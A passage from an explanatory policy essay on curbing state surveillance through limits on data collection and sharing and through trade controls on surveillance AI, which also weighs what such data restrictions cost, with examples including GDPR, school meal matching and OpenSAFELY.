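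The objection is weaker where power is divided. The IRS resisted ICE before a court stopped it from sharing addresses, and 20 states went to court over Medicaid data. The IRS and the states could resist because a law already existed and they had their own reasons to enforce it. A determined president can wear down this resistance. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give officials full access to unclassified records for finding waste and fraud.

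Limits on collecting data should survive a change of government better than limits on using it. A new government can repeal a ban on sharing in a day, but it needs months or years to build a register that does not exist. The German occupiers of the Netherlands had the Dutch register from their first day. But a modern state cannot collect taxes or pay pensions without fairly good records, so this protection is realistic only for data the state can do without, such as religion, ancestry or everybody's location.

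For people in countries without independent courts, most of the remaining protection has to come from abroad. Beraja and colleagues suggest that countries regulate trade in surveillance AI as they regulate weapons-related technology or goods made with child labour. Treating it like goods made with child labour would give importers a reason to refuse software trained on data collected for repression. Such a ban could reduce companies' reward for supplying the police in Xinjiang, if enough rich countries joined and could find out where the training data came from.

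### What data controls cost

Restrictions on data affect many people who have nothing to do with surveillance. After the GDPR took effect, Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to a long-running American study of the genetics of type 2 diabetes, because the US National Institutes of Health could not give the guarantees European law required. Filtering training data also has drawbacks. Hausenloy and colleagues note that a model may need racist text in its training data to recognize racism.

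Public services often depend on joining databases. American schools match pupils against food-assistance records so that poor children can get free meals without their parents applying. A general ban on joining databases would end such schemes along with ELITE's address searches. Pandemics create pressure to relax the rules, and Feldstein warns that intrusive measures from the last pandemic may outlive it, even though many governments never got their systems fully working.

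Weak controls can also lead people to withhold data that the state needs for benign purposes. An immigrant who expects ICE to read Medicaid's files may avoid seeing a doctor, and a family may skip the census or not sign a child up for school meals.

Letting people use data without possessing it can reduce the conflict. OpenSAFELY, a British system that researchers built during the COVID-19 pandemic, allows analysis of the health records of tens of millions of patients. Researchers send in their code and get back summary tables, while the records stay where they are and a public log lists every analysis. This works because researchers want totals, such as how many people had a disease. It would not help an officer looking for someone to arrest, who needs a name and address that such a system is designed not to release.
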